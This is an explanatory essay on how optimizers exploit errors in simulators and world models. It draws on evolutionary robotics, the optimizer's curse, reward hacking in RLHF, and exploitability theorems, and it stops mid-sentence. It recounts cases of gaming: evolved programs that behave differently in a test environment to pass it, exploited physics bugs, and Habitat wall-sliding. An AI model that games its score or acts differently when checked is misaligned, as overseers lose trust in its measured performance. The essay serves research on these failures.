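# Simulator exploitation in evolutionary robotics as a precedent for optimizing against imperfect world models

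## Simulators, world models and the reality gap

Evolutionary robotics is the design of robot controllers, and sometimes robot bodies, by a computational version of natural selection. A program generates many random controllers, then repeatedly measures how well each one performs a task, drops most of the poor ones and makes altered copies of the rest. Researchers usually measure performance in a simulator, a program that uses physical equations to predict how the robot will move and what its sensors will register. Controllers often score well in the simulator and then fail on the physical robot, partly because no simulator is exact and partly because selection tends to favor controllers whose high scores depend on the simulator's errors.

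That second part matters outside robotics too. Engineers now train far larger systems against models of the world, and some AI safety proposals call for proving a system safe relative to such a model. A "world model" here is anything that predicts what follows from an action. It can be a simulator written by hand or a learned model, which is a program, usually a neural network, fitted to recorded data.

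### Why evolutionary robotics relies on simulators

Researchers evolve robot controllers in simulation mainly to save time. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, put the number of fitness assessments in a typical evolutionary run in the hundreds of thousands, and a physical robot has to perform each one in real time. Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, evolved a controller entirely on hardware, using a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 55 millimetres across. The run took 65 hours (100 generations of about 39 minutes each) but included only 8,000 assessments. At the same pace, 200,000 assessments would take more than two months of continuous driving.

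Jakobi lists other problems with hardware: batteries run down, something has to return the robot to its starting point, and machines break under constant random battering. Floreano and Mondada avoided many of these problems by choosing a very sturdy robot, which ran for weeks while crashing into walls most of the time. They also doubted that simulation saves as much time as people suppose, since using a real camera can be faster than computing what it would see, and a realistic simulator may take a programmer months to build. These objections were reasonable but did not change the field's habits. *20 Years of Reality Gap*, a short retrospective on more than two decades of work, reported that most experiments still took place in simulation and that nothing suggested this would change.

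### One generation on a two-wheeled robot

The controller in the Khepera experiment was a small neural network with eight inputs, one for each infrared proximity sensor, and two outputs, one for each wheel motor. It also had some feedback links between the outputs. About twenty numbers completely determined its behaviour. A string of these numbers served as a chromosome, and each generation consisted of 80 such strings, with random values in the first generation.

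The program took each string in turn, built the corresponding network and let it drive the robot round a narrow corridor for 80 actions of 300 milliseconds, which makes 24 seconds. Five seconds of random wheel movement followed, so that the next controller would not simply inherit a lucky position. (Eighty turns of 29 seconds give the 39 minutes.) While the robot drove, the program recorded a score:

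Φ = V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

Here V is the average rotation speed of the wheels, Δv is the difference between the two wheel speeds, and i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The first factor rewards speed, the second rewards driving straight, and the third rewards keeping clear of walls. Because the factors are multiplied, a robot scores close to zero if it spins on the spot, however fast its wheels turn, or if it is right up against a wall.

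The program then selected parents at random, favoring those with higher scores, so a good string tended to leave several copies and a bad one none. It occasionally swapped parts of two parents' strings. Mutation shifted roughly a fifth of the numbers by a random amount of up to 0.5. The new strings formed the next generation, and by about the fiftieth generation the best controllers drove smooth laps without touching the walls.

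Moving this process into a simulator changes only the evaluation, and encoding, selection and mutation can stay the same. Jakobi built a deliberately crude simulator of the same robot, with about 300 lines of code and two look-up tables. Ten times per simulated second, the program multiplied the motor signals by a constant to get wheel speeds, moved the virtual robot along its heading, and turned it in proportion to the difference between the wheel speeds. It then estimated the distance to each wall from the new position and converted the distances into infrared readings with a linear rule. The controller used those readings to produce the next motor signals.

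A result from the hardware run shows why this substitution is risky. The Khepera is round and drives equally well in both directions, and its score did not depend on which one it chose. In every run, the controllers came to drive with the side that had better sensor coverage in front, because those that drove the other way got stuck in corners. They also settled at a top speed of 48 millimetres per second, although the motors could reach 80. The sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds, so a faster robot would have hit walls before detecting them. Nobody had specified either trait. Selection had fitted the controllers to details of the body and the corridor, and since both were real, the fit was useful. In a simulator, selection also fits controllers to details of the simulator. *Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion* (2019) notes that this fine-tuning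 extends to the areas where the simulator disagrees with the real world.

### The same loop in reinforcement learning and planning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, and its vocabulary maps closely onto the one above. A policy is a rule that maps observations to actions; evolutionary roboticists call it a controller. After each step the policy earns a reward, which is just a number, and the total over a run is the return, or in the older vocabulary the fitness. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of current robot learning, write the expected return of a policy π in an environment M in a form that amounts to this:

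J(π, M) = average of (R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …)

R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Training is a search for the policy with the highest J. If M is a simulator, the search maximizes return in the simulator.

An evolutionary algorithm needs only the total reward at the end of a run. Reinforcement learning usually also uses the individual rewards to decide how to adjust the policy. This difference affects the speed of the search, and can do so greatly for large networks, but it does not change the objective. The two kinds of method also compete on the same problems. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that several groups got competitive results when they used evolutionary algorithms to train neural networks to play Atari video games.

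A planner does not need a stored policy. A common kind uses a model to predict the outcomes of many possible action sequences, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and then repeats the process from the resulting state. A rollout is the sequence of steps that the model predicts, whether a planner or a policy chooses the actions, and its horizon is the number of steps it covers. A simulated copy of the Khepera trial would be a rollout with a horizon of 80 actions. All three procedures count as optimizers here because they propose behaviour, use a model to predict the consequences, and keep whatever has the best predicted score.

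None of them has to use a model. Reinforcement learning can run directly on a physical robot, as evolution did on the Khepera, and then there are no model errors to find. Once training does take place in a model, someone must eventually move the policy to the real system. That step is transfer, and it succeeds if performance holds up. The reality gap is the difference between the two performances:

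gap(π) = | J(π, simulator) − J(π, reality) |

Aljalbout and colleagues call this quantity the performance gap and keep "reality gap" for the difference between the simulated and real environments. The older usage attaches the gap to a particular policy, which is more useful for studying optimizers because two policies from the same simulator can have very different gaps. Under Jakobi's looser test, a controller transferred successfully if the real robot did the job, even if it did so somewhat differently from the simulated one.

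### Inaccuracy, exploitation and a misstated score

A controller can fail on the robot for at least three reasons, which call for different repairs, so it is not enough to say that the simulator was wrong.

The simulator may simply be inaccurate. Jakobi's Khepera simulator ignored momentum and treated the sensors very roughly, but controllers evolved in it worked on the real robot. His explanation was that a simulation has to be right only about the features a controller relies on, so a model can be wrong about many other things without making the controller fail in reality. For example, there is little point in modelling the colour of objects for a robot that has only sonar.

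Model exploitation occurs when the optimizer settles on behaviour that scores well because the model is wrong. The same experiment could have produced it. The robot had to drive through a T-shaped maze and turn at the junction towards the side where it had earlier passed a lamp. To keep the program simple, Jakobi modelled the maze as two plain corridors. When the virtual robot reached the end of the first, the program moved it to the middle of the second, facing the wall. This left a continuous wall behind the robot, where the real maze has an opening. A controller that evolved to steer by that wall could have scored perfectly in simulation and got lost in the real maze. Jakobi saw this danger and made the readings from that stretch of wall unreliable.

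If the score is misstated, a designer can get an unwanted result even when the model is perfectly accurate. Floreano and Mondada's formula measures how fast the wheels turn, not how far the robot travels. Their experiment used no simulator, but a robot on a slippery floor, well away from any wall, could still earn a high score by spinning its wheels in place. Lehman and colleagues describe a real case from the work of Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks in the early 1990s. Sims hoped they would walk and scored them on average speed over the ground, but he got tall, rigid creatures that gained their speed by toppling over.

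One can tell the last two apart by carrying out the behaviour for real and applying the same score. A real tall tower also falls, so Sims's creatures would have kept their score, and the fault lay in what he measured. Other creatures of his swam at impossible speeds by twitching in a way that made the simulator's numerical errors add up. Their score would have fallen sharply in real water, so the fault lay in the simulator. The test is useful because existing labels for these cases are not always reliable. Lehman and colleagues classify as a misstated score a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms that ended with all the atoms at a single point in space. The physicists did want low energy, but their energy model gave the wrong value for that arrangement, so on this test the fault was in the model.

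Telling exploitation from plain inaccuracy is harder, because it requires knowing how well the model predicts the results of policies that the optimizer did not choose. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) provides unusually good data on this. The researchers evolved gaits for a four-legged robot whose controller had two adjustable numbers, and scored each gait by the distance covered in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best gaits in simulation covered an average of 1,294 millimetres. The same gaits averaged 411 millimetres on the robot, with a standard deviation of 425. Because the controller had only two parameters, the researchers could chart the whole range of possible controllers, using 5,500 trials in the simulator and another 5,500 on the robot. Many controllers covered more than 900 millimetres in both. But others in one region scored high in simulation and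 performed very badly on the robot, largely because the simulator handled slipping feet and unstable gaits poorly.

The simulator was fairly accurate for much of the range of gaits, so the size of the reality gap depended on which gait the search settled on. Distance walked was the right score because it was what the designers wanted, but the simulator predicted it wrongly for some gaits.

### No intention required

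Accounts of these failures often use words like "cheat" and "outwit", which are fine as shorthand but suggest a mind at work. The Khepera's controller was a string of about twenty numbers, with no representation of the simulator or the real robot. Mutation changes the numbers at random, and selection compares scores. If a change happens to exploit a flaw in the simulator and raises the score, the string leaves more copies. Mouret and colleagues write that optimization algorithms have "no reason to avoid exploiting" whatever a simulator models badly, whereas engineers usually have a feel for the limits of their tools and avoid designs that depend on what those tools get wrong. The algorithm lacks this knowledge because the score doesn't indicate which predictions are unreliable.

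### From small controllers to strong optimizers

It is unclear how far results from such small systems apply to much stronger ones. Mouret and colleagues say that the same issue arises with every other optimization algorithm, but their own measurements come from a robot with two adjustable parameters. More recent work partly supports their claim. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies trained in today's simulators, some of which run thousands of robots at once, can achieve great performance "simply by abusing modeling inaccuracies". But their survey also reports that policies trained in simulation have beaten human champions at drone racing, so hard optimization against an imperfect model does not always fail.

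The comparison is uncertain in several places. A stronger optimizer tries more behaviours and could find errors that a small evolutionary run would miss. It could also have an engineer's knowledge of where a model is likely to be wrong, and it is unclear whether that would lead it away from the errors or towards them. Learned models may be wrong in different places from hand-written physics. A roboticist who doubts a controller can test it on the robot for ten seconds, but that is not an option when the first real failure would be a disaster.

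## How selection favours a model's errors

A search through a model tends to overrate whatever it picks, even when the model has no consistent bias. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decision makers who choose the option with the highest estimated value. Even if the estimates are right on average, the chosen option is on average worth less than its estimate. An option can rank first because it is good or because its value was overestimated, and usually both contribute.

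Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, works through their simplest case. Three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who believes it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With ten options the figure is 1.54. The general proof takes one line. Let w be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is really the best:

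estimate(w) − value(w) ≥ estimate(w) − value(b) ≥ estimate(b) − value(b)

The left inequality holds because b is worth at least as much as w, and the right one because w has the highest estimate. The last expression averages zero because b does not depend on the estimates and its estimate is right on average. The disappointment on the left therefore averages zero or more.

The effect shrinks when the best option is far ahead of the others, because errors then rarely change which option is chosen. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values were a fixed distance apart, but a mistake in their simulation model made the disappointment look too small. For true values one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figure from 0.22 to 0.54.

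Errors that all the options share do less harm, because selection can act only on errors that differ between candidates. In another example that Ben-Haim takes from the paper, two equally good options each have an estimate that is too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, so on average the winner looks better than it is. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the winner is not overrated on average. Similarly, a simulator that overestimates every gait's distance by 50 millimetres still ranks the gaits correctly.

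### More search when the errors are ordinary

Suppose an evolutionary run tries 1,000 robot controllers whose true scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The simulator adds an independent, normally distributed error with the same mean and standard deviation. The simulated scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 46 in the simulator. Because true scores and errors vary equally, on average each contributes half of the winner's simulated score, which puts its true score at about 23.

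A designer who believed the simulated score of 46 would expect twice the controller's real performance. But 23 is still a good result, since a controller picked at random is worth zero on average and a perfect simulator would have found one worth about 32. A longer search increases both the real performance and the overestimate from 23 points to 31. With 100,000 candidates, the winner looks about 62 points better than average and is really about 31 better. Even a much worse simulator, with errors of 30 points instead of 10, would be of some use. With the original number of candidates, its winner would look just over 100 points better than average and really be about 10 better.

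*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by one of three statisticians who worked out the same effect independently of Smith and Winkler, likewise explains that the estimate is over-optimistic but the choice itself need not be a bad one. Smith and Winkler proposed correcting each estimate by combining it with a prior belief about what such options are usually worth, which pulls high estimates down. In the robot example, the correction halves every simulated score and leaves the ranking unchanged. If the simulator were less reliable for some controllers than for others, the correction would pull the less reliable scores down further and could change the winner.

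Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions come from. For a simulator, someone would have to know how large its errors are for behaviours that nobody has tried on the robot. An analyst with noisy measurements can take more of them, but repeating a simulation doesn't help, because a deterministic simulator that overrates a controller will overrate it by the same amount every time.

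### A rare bug

Suppose the simulator also has a rare physics bug, with everything else as before. One controller in 10,000 triggers the bug and gains 100 false points, but the true value of these controllers is zero on the same scale. Without the bug, the best of even 100,000 candidates scores only about 62, so a controller that triggers it will win whenever the search includes one.

| Candidates tried | Winner's simulated score without the bug | Winner's true score without the bug | Chance that the search includes a buggy candidate | Average true score of the winner with the bug |
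|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 | 18 | 1% | 18 |
| 1,000 | 46 | 23 | 10% | 21 |
| 10,000 | 54 | 27 | 63% | 10 |
| 100,000 | 62 | 31 | over 99.99% | 0 |

With 100 candidates, the bug makes almost no difference. Real performance peaks at around 1,000 candidates, then falls, and at 100,000 the search does no better than picking a controller at random. The simulated score rises throughout the table, so a designer couldn't detect the decline from that score alone. A jump to 100 might make an attentive designer suspicious, since it is seven standard deviations above the average. A bug that produced a score of 65 would be much harder to notice and would still beat nearly all the candidates that don't exploit it.

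Ordinary accuracy checks would probably miss this bug. Averaged over all controllers, it adds 0.01 points to the simulated score, and it raises the standard deviation of the errors from 10 to about 10.05. An engineer who tested 100 randomly chosen controllers on the real robot would have a 99% chance of missing it. The test results would be accurate for typical controllers but might not apply to the atypical one an optimizer returns.

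### The tail of the errors

The two cases differ in the tail of the error distribution, that is, how quickly errors become rarer as they become larger. With normal errors, a simulated score of 46 could come from an error of 46 and a true score of zero, or from 23 points of each. The even split is about 200 times more likely, because one extreme coincidence is much rarer than two moderate ones. High scores are therefore evidence of real quality, and higher scores are stronger evidence. With the bug, a score of 100 is easy to explain without any real quality. The bug turns up once in 10,000 candidates, while reaching 100 without it would take a coincidence of roughly one in a trillion.

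*Catastrophic Goodhart* applies this distinction to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. In this kind of training, developers train a language model to score well on a reward function fitted to human judgments, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that if the errors in the reward are light-tailed, meaning that errors become rare very quickly as their size increases, loosening the penalty lets the best policies become as useful as one likes. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model.

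*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) concerns errors in a reward function, not in a world model, but the same arithmetic applies because a simulated score is also a true score plus an error. The reward models tested looked light-tailed, which is fairly reassuring. Failure is not certain even in the heavy-tailed case. The paper notes that only some high-scoring policies are useless, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. It also notes that putting an upper limit on the reward prevents the problem.

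A failure of this kind returns performance to where it started, which is milder than the word "catastrophic" suggests. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an Alignment Forum discussion of the same idea, explains that unlimited harm cannot occur under its assumptions, because it takes the error to be independent of true quality. The bug example makes a similar assumption, that buggy controllers are worth zero. If triggering the bug required a gait that throws the robot onto its back, and such controllers were truly worth −50, the last entry in the table would be −50.

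Light-tailed errors can also do damage if they aren't independent of the true scores. If every controller's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20, the top-scoring candidate of 1,000 has a true score of about 14. Suppose an engineer then makes the simulator exact for every controller whose true score is more than 10 points from the average, but leaves the errors unchanged for the rest. The excellent controllers now get accurate scores, which rarely exceed about 35, while some mediocre controller has an error of 50 or 60 points and is selected. Its true score can't be above 10, so the search result is worse even though the simulator is more accurate.

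These calculations all treat candidates as independent draws, but in evolution new candidates are modified copies of earlier ones. If a controller benefits slightly from an error, its offspring inherit the benefit and later generations can enlarge it, so a search may reach an extreme error much sooner than random sampling would. But selection can't guide the search towards a bug that only one exact setting triggers, because nearby settings give no partial benefit. An evolutionary run could pass close to such a bug many times without finding it.

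### How errors grow over a rollout

The error in a controller's score, treated so far as a single quantity, arises over a rollout, in which each prediction starts from the state the previous one produced. If a simulator puts the robot slightly too far from a wall, the next sensor reading is wrong, so the controller responds to a situation the real robot isn't in.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives a way to track how a model's errors build up over time. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next state, for any state and any action. If a real action leads to a fall 1% of the time and the model leaves out falls, then δ is at least 0.01. If the model and the real system start in the same state, their probability distributions over the robot's state overlap by at least 1 − δ after one step. Each further step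 preserves at least that fraction of the remaining overlap, so at least (1 − δ)ᵗ is left after t steps. With δ = 0.01, the guaranteed overlap is 90% after ten steps, 45% after 80 (the length of a Khepera trial) and 37% after 100.

The simulation lemma turns errors at single steps into a limit on the error in the total score. Kearns and Singh proved it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), because they needed to know when a learning algorithm had explored an environment well enough to plan with its own model of it. They worked with a Markov decision process, which is a set of states and actions with a probability for each next state and a reward for each step. Their condition is that every reward and every transition probability in the model is within some small α of the true one. The lemma then guarantees that any policy's return in the model is within ε of its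 real return, provided α is small enough. The permitted α is proportional to

(ε / (N × T × G))²

where N is the number of states, T the horizon and G the largest total reward obtainable in T steps.

The proof sets aside transitions so improbable that the policy will hardly ever make them. For the remaining transitions, a small absolute error in a probability is also a small relative error, say at most 1%. The probability of a path of T steps is the product of T such probabilities, so in the model it is at most (1.01)ᵀ times its real value, with a similar lower limit. Kearns and Singh choose α so that this factor stays close to 1. Doubling the horizon cuts the permitted error to a quarter or less, which is demanding but much better than a requirement that tightened exponentially.

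A modern version of the lemma is easier to use. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, the effective horizon is h = 1/(1 − γ), which is also the highest possible return. If the model has the rewards right, the error in any policy's return is at most γδh². Lobel and Parr showed that this overstates the damage on long horizons, because it counts probability as going astray again when it has already gone astray. They replaced it with a limit that no one can improve:

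B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

A robot that earns one point for each step it stays upright can reach this limit. Suppose its gait never fails in the simulator but has a 1% chance of falling at each real step, after which it earns nothing. With an effective horizon of 10, the simulator predicts a return of 10, but the true return is 9.2. With a horizon of 100, the simulator predicts 100, but the true return is about 50. The error per step is the same in both cases, but making the horizon ten times as long makes the total error about 60 times as large, which is the basic argument for short rollouts.

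The lemma compares the same policy in the model and in reality. Lobel and Parr also bound what a designer loses by choosing the policy that looks best in the model instead of the one that is best in reality. The model can underrate the best policy by at most B and overrate the chosen one by at most B, so the loss is at most 2B. With a horizon of 10 and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 1.65 points out of a possible 10.

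The loss cannot exceed 2B even if the optimizer searches every possible policy, so a bound on the error per step is attractive to anyone who wants to prove a system safe. However, δ is the error for the worst state and action, while engineers usually measure a model's average error on typical data. In the bug example, the average error barely changes, but a single step that triggers the fault might bring δ close to 1, which would make the limit too loose to be useful.

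### When a model reverses a ranking

A model can predict scores badly and still be a good guide to which policy is better. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, therefore define model exploitation through rankings. A model is exploitable, relative to a task and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J(π, model) > J(π′, model) and J(π′, reality) > J(π, reality)

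where J is the expected return. If one gait covers 1,300 millimetres in the simulator and another covers 1,000, while on the robot they cover 400 and 900, that pair makes the simulator exploitable. A simulator that doubled every distance would not be exploitable, despite its large errors. The definition describes a relation between the model and reality, and an optimizer need not be involved at all.

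Their main theorem is that this kind of reversal is almost unavoidable in large policy sets. A policy here assigns a probability to each action in each state, such as turning left 30% of the time when a wall is near. The theorem applies to any policy set that contains an open subset, meaning that it includes some policy and every policy that differs from it only slightly. On such a set, a model is exploitable unless its ranking of the policies exactly matches their ranking in reality, all the policies have the same return in the model, or all have the same return in reality.

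At each policy, the proof compares the direction of change in the action probabilities that raises the return in the model fastest with the direction that raises the real return fastest. If the two directions are not parallel, some other direction improves the return in the model and worsens the real return, and a small step forwards and a small step backwards along it give the reversed pair. If they are exactly opposite, a small step along either one is enough. A reversed pair can be avoided only if the two directions coincide everywhere in the open subset. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that the model and reality must then rank all policies identically, because the return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so agreement in a small region extends to the whole space.

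The theorem can sound stronger than it is, because any two rankings that differ must either reverse some pair of policies or differ only in their ties, with one treating as equal policies that the other tells apart. The theorem rules out only the second case. On a policy set with an open subset, a simulator that scores a better and a worse gait as equal must also rank some worse policy above a better one, unless it gives every policy the same score.

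Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that reversals still exist even among policies whose return is within any fixed margin of the best, and among policies that are almost deterministic. But if the margin is 0.1, the returns of any two policies within it differ by at most 0.1, measured in the model or in reality, whichever defines the margin. A reversal between them can therefore be very small by that measure.

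The theorem does not apply when a designer chooses among ten finished controllers, because that set has no open subset. It also does not directly cover the four-legged robot of Mouret and colleagues, whose controller had only two adjustable numbers. A reversal would still occur there if the two directions of improvement were not parallel.

### How this differs from reward hacking

Reward hacking is the corresponding failure for a misstated score. Bhamidipaty and colleagues copy their definition from the one Skalse and colleagues (2022) gave for reward hacking, which compares two reward functions in one environment. The earlier proofs don't carry over, because a policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards but a nonlinear function of the transition probabilities. The probabilities must also be nonnegative and sum to 1, whereas rewards can be any numbers.

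Whenever a wrong model reverses the ranking of two policies, Bhamidipaty and colleagues can construct a wrong reward function that reverses the same ranking in the true environment. This function rewards whatever the overrated policy does more often. The converse does not always hold. Suppose the reward depends only on which of two buttons the policy presses, and not on what happens next. A wrong reward function can then favour the wrong button, but a model's errors about what happens next cannot change the score.

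For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues had shown that under mild conditions there is always a simplified reward function, which loses some distinctions between policies but reverses none. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that the same conditions do not guarantee a simplified model. Their counterexample has three policies, one that always earns the full reward, one that never earns any and one in between. Every possible model ranks these three correctly, so the guarantee fails because no model loses a distinction, not because any model reverses one. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave open when a useful simplified model exists for a finite set.

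### The safe horizon

Because tiny reversals matter little in practice, Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define a version with a threshold. A model is ε-exploitable if it prefers π by more than ε while π′ is really better by more than ε. Using the limit B from Lobel and Parr, they derive how far ahead one can plan before such a reversal becomes possible:

H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

If the effective horizon is no longer than H, the model cannot score one policy more than ε above another that is better in reality by more than ε. For such a reversal to happen, the model's errors on the two policies would have to add up to more than 2ε. Each error is at most B, so B would have to exceed ε, but B equals ε at horizon H and is no larger at shorter horizons.

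If ε = 1, the most a policy can earn in a single step, and δ = 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, so H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11. A model that misplaces at most 1% of the probability at each step therefore supports planning about 11 steps ahead. For ε = 1, the formula reduces to H = 1 + 1/√δ, so reducing δ a hundredfold, to 0.0001, raises H only to 101. An effective horizon of 80 would need δ to be about 0.00016.

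The limit is tight, meaning that some models reach it. In the worst case, one action keeps the robot in a rewarding state, another drops it out of that state with probability δ, and the model swaps them. Most models are wrong in less damaging ways. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compare their limit with four small examples, each with three states, an effective horizon of 10 and policies that depend on one adjustable number. One model had δ = 0.14 and reversed nothing, although the formula allowed reversals of up to 5.58. Two others did reverse rankings, but the one with the larger error was less exploitable. It had δ = 0.81 and reversed rankings by up to 0.66, while the one with δ = 0.64 reversed them by up to 4.35. When the horizon is longer than H, the limit therefore does not rule out a large reversal, but one need not occur.

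The measure δ is also very strict for physical systems, because it measures whether the model puts probability on the right state and ignores how near a wrong state is. If a simulator always puts the robot one millimetre from its true position, and the states are fine enough to distinguish the two, then δ = 1 and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is two steps. The same simulator could be good enough for most walking tasks. Lobel and Parr mention other research that derives similar bounds for smooth dynamics, where a small displacement counts as a small error. Such a bound would suit robots better.

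### From a reversed pair to a failed search

The theorem shows that reversed pairs exist, but this doesn't mean that any sufficiently strong optimizer will fail. For that, the optimizer must also settle on an overrated policy, and the loss must be large enough to matter. A reversed pair guarantees neither, since it might consist of two poor gaits that no search would keep.

The two examples with 10-point errors show that the share of controller pairs ranked in the wrong order is, on its own, a poor guide to the result of a search. With ordinary errors, the simulator misranks 25% of randomly chosen pairs, yet every increase in search improves the real result. Adding the rare bug raises that share by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, yet a long search then produces nothing of real value. This happens because the controllers overrated by the bug are at the very top of the simulator's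 ranking, so a strong optimizer is bound to find them.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues point out that the theorem and the safe horizon also apply only to finite sets of states and actions. Real robots move through continuous space and see only part of their surroundings, and the researchers leave both complications to future work. There is little reason to expect imperfect models to become harmless there. But how bad the exploits are, and how much search it takes to find them, depends on the particular simulator's errors and on whether small changes to a controller lead towards exploiting them.

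## Exploits found in hand-built simulators

Most published accounts of simulator exploits are anecdotes. Lehman and colleagues collected theirs through mailing lists for researchers who evolve programs and virtual organisms, and published 32 of the 90 submissions they received. Some describe scores that didn't capture what the researchers wanted, and others describe surprising but sound solutions. Several are clear cases of model exploitation, described in enough detail to show what went wrong and how the researchers responded.

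### Free energy

Karl Sims's virtual swimmers, which reached impossible speeds by twitching, benefited from the way his simulator advanced time. It used the Euler method, which takes the forces and speeds at one instant, treats them as constant for a short step and moves everything accordingly. Real forces change during the step, and the method misses the change. A weight bobbing on a frictionless spring shows the effect. Its energy should stay constant, but each Euler step multiplies it by

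1 + (ωΔt)²

where Δt is the length of the step and ω is the rate of oscillation in radians per second. If ωΔt is 0.01, the energy grows by 0.01% per step, which a little friction would hide. If the weight oscillates ten times as fast, the energy grows by 1% per step and doubles in about 70 steps. Sims's simulator had the same weakness, so rapid twitching gave the creatures energy that no muscle had supplied.

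Sims's jumping creatures used a bug in the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the error threw it into the air. After he patched such faults, the creatures evolved other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots built from small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, on the assumption that small bodies were more stable. The robots then evolved to have only a few cells. During one long step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them out with an upward force, which added energy and made the robots vibrate swiftly across the ground. The researchers set a larger minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground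 and changed the rule for the time step. Under the original rule, a robot's body determined how accurately it was simulated, so selection could favour bodies that were simulated less accurately.

### Suspicious results

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for stopping aircraft on the deck of a carrier. The plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on them. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. He found no bugs in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. Some solutions produced forces too large for the program to store, and the stored number rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore scored landings as perfectly gentle when they would have put enormous force on the plane and pilot. Lehman and colleagues credit this episode with early ideas for deliberately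 using evolution to find software bugs.

An implausibly good result can also be genuine. Babak Hodjat evolved a set of rules for a multiplexer, a device that forwards one selected input, and got a solution with seemingly too few rules to work. He and his colleagues expected to find a fault in the scoring, so they tested the solution on every possible case, and it passed them all. The rules relied on a real feature of the logic engine, the order in which it evaluated them. Nobody can test a walking gait or an aircraft landing on every possible case, because there are infinitely many.

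Simulator errors that make a task harder are easier to spot than errors that raise scores, which look like progress. When David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved controllers for a simulated robot arm, a change to the simulator had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor. Evolution took five times as long as before, which prompted them to look at the arm's behaviour. It was whipping its elbow round so that inertia turned the whole arm towards the target.

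Patching an error doesn't always solve the problem. The physicists whose model had assigned very low energies to carbon atoms sharing a single point changed it to forbid this, but a second search found other arrangements with very low energies that broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration. They had tested the model well, but probably only on the sort of arrangement a physicist would consider.

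### Tests that differ from normal conditions

Charles Ofria's experiment used a separate test environment as a model of normal conditions, though it simulated no physics. He was studying small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in the test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while, then rose. Ofria eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Programs that stopped copying when they received those inputs passed the test, then copied faster in the main environment.

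He changed the test inputs to match the random mix in the main environment. Copying rates still rose, because some programs now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still copy itself faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

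Kai Olav Ellefsen and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to evolve neural networks that could learn which objects were safe to eat. Some high-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could do well by reversing whatever had happened last time. Putting the objects in random order solved the problem. Lehman and colleagues class this case and Ofria's as misstated scores, but in both cases the researchers applied a sound measure under the wrong conditions. The networks would have scored badly if food and poison had come in no fixed order, and Ofria's programs got a misleadingly low copying rate in the test.

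### Sliding along walls

A better-measured case comes from Habitat, a simulator that reproduces building interiors in 3D. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) asked whether scores in Habitat predicted how well a real wheeled robot would perform. The robot was given the distance and direction to a point and had to reach it. At each step it could turn 30 degrees, move forward 25 centimetres or stop. The researchers trained each policy by reinforcement learning for 500 million steps, nearly 800 times as many actions as in the whole evolutionary run on the Khepera.

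When the virtual robot hit a wall, Habitat moved it along the wall instead of stopping it. Several other simulators did the same, because sliding makes control smoother for a human user. The policies learned to drive into obstacles and slide around them. The scoring also favored this, because it measured each move as a straight line from start to end, even if that line passed through a wall. On the real robot, bump sensors make it stop on contact.

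Kadian and colleagues found the exploit after comparing nine policies in simulation and in a laboratory. They arranged cardboard obstacles in a room in three different ways, scanned each arrangement into Habitat and gave every policy 45 runs in the room and 45 matching runs in the simulator. The real runs took 40.5 hours, while the simulated ones took less than a minute. To summarize the comparison they used what they called the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores:

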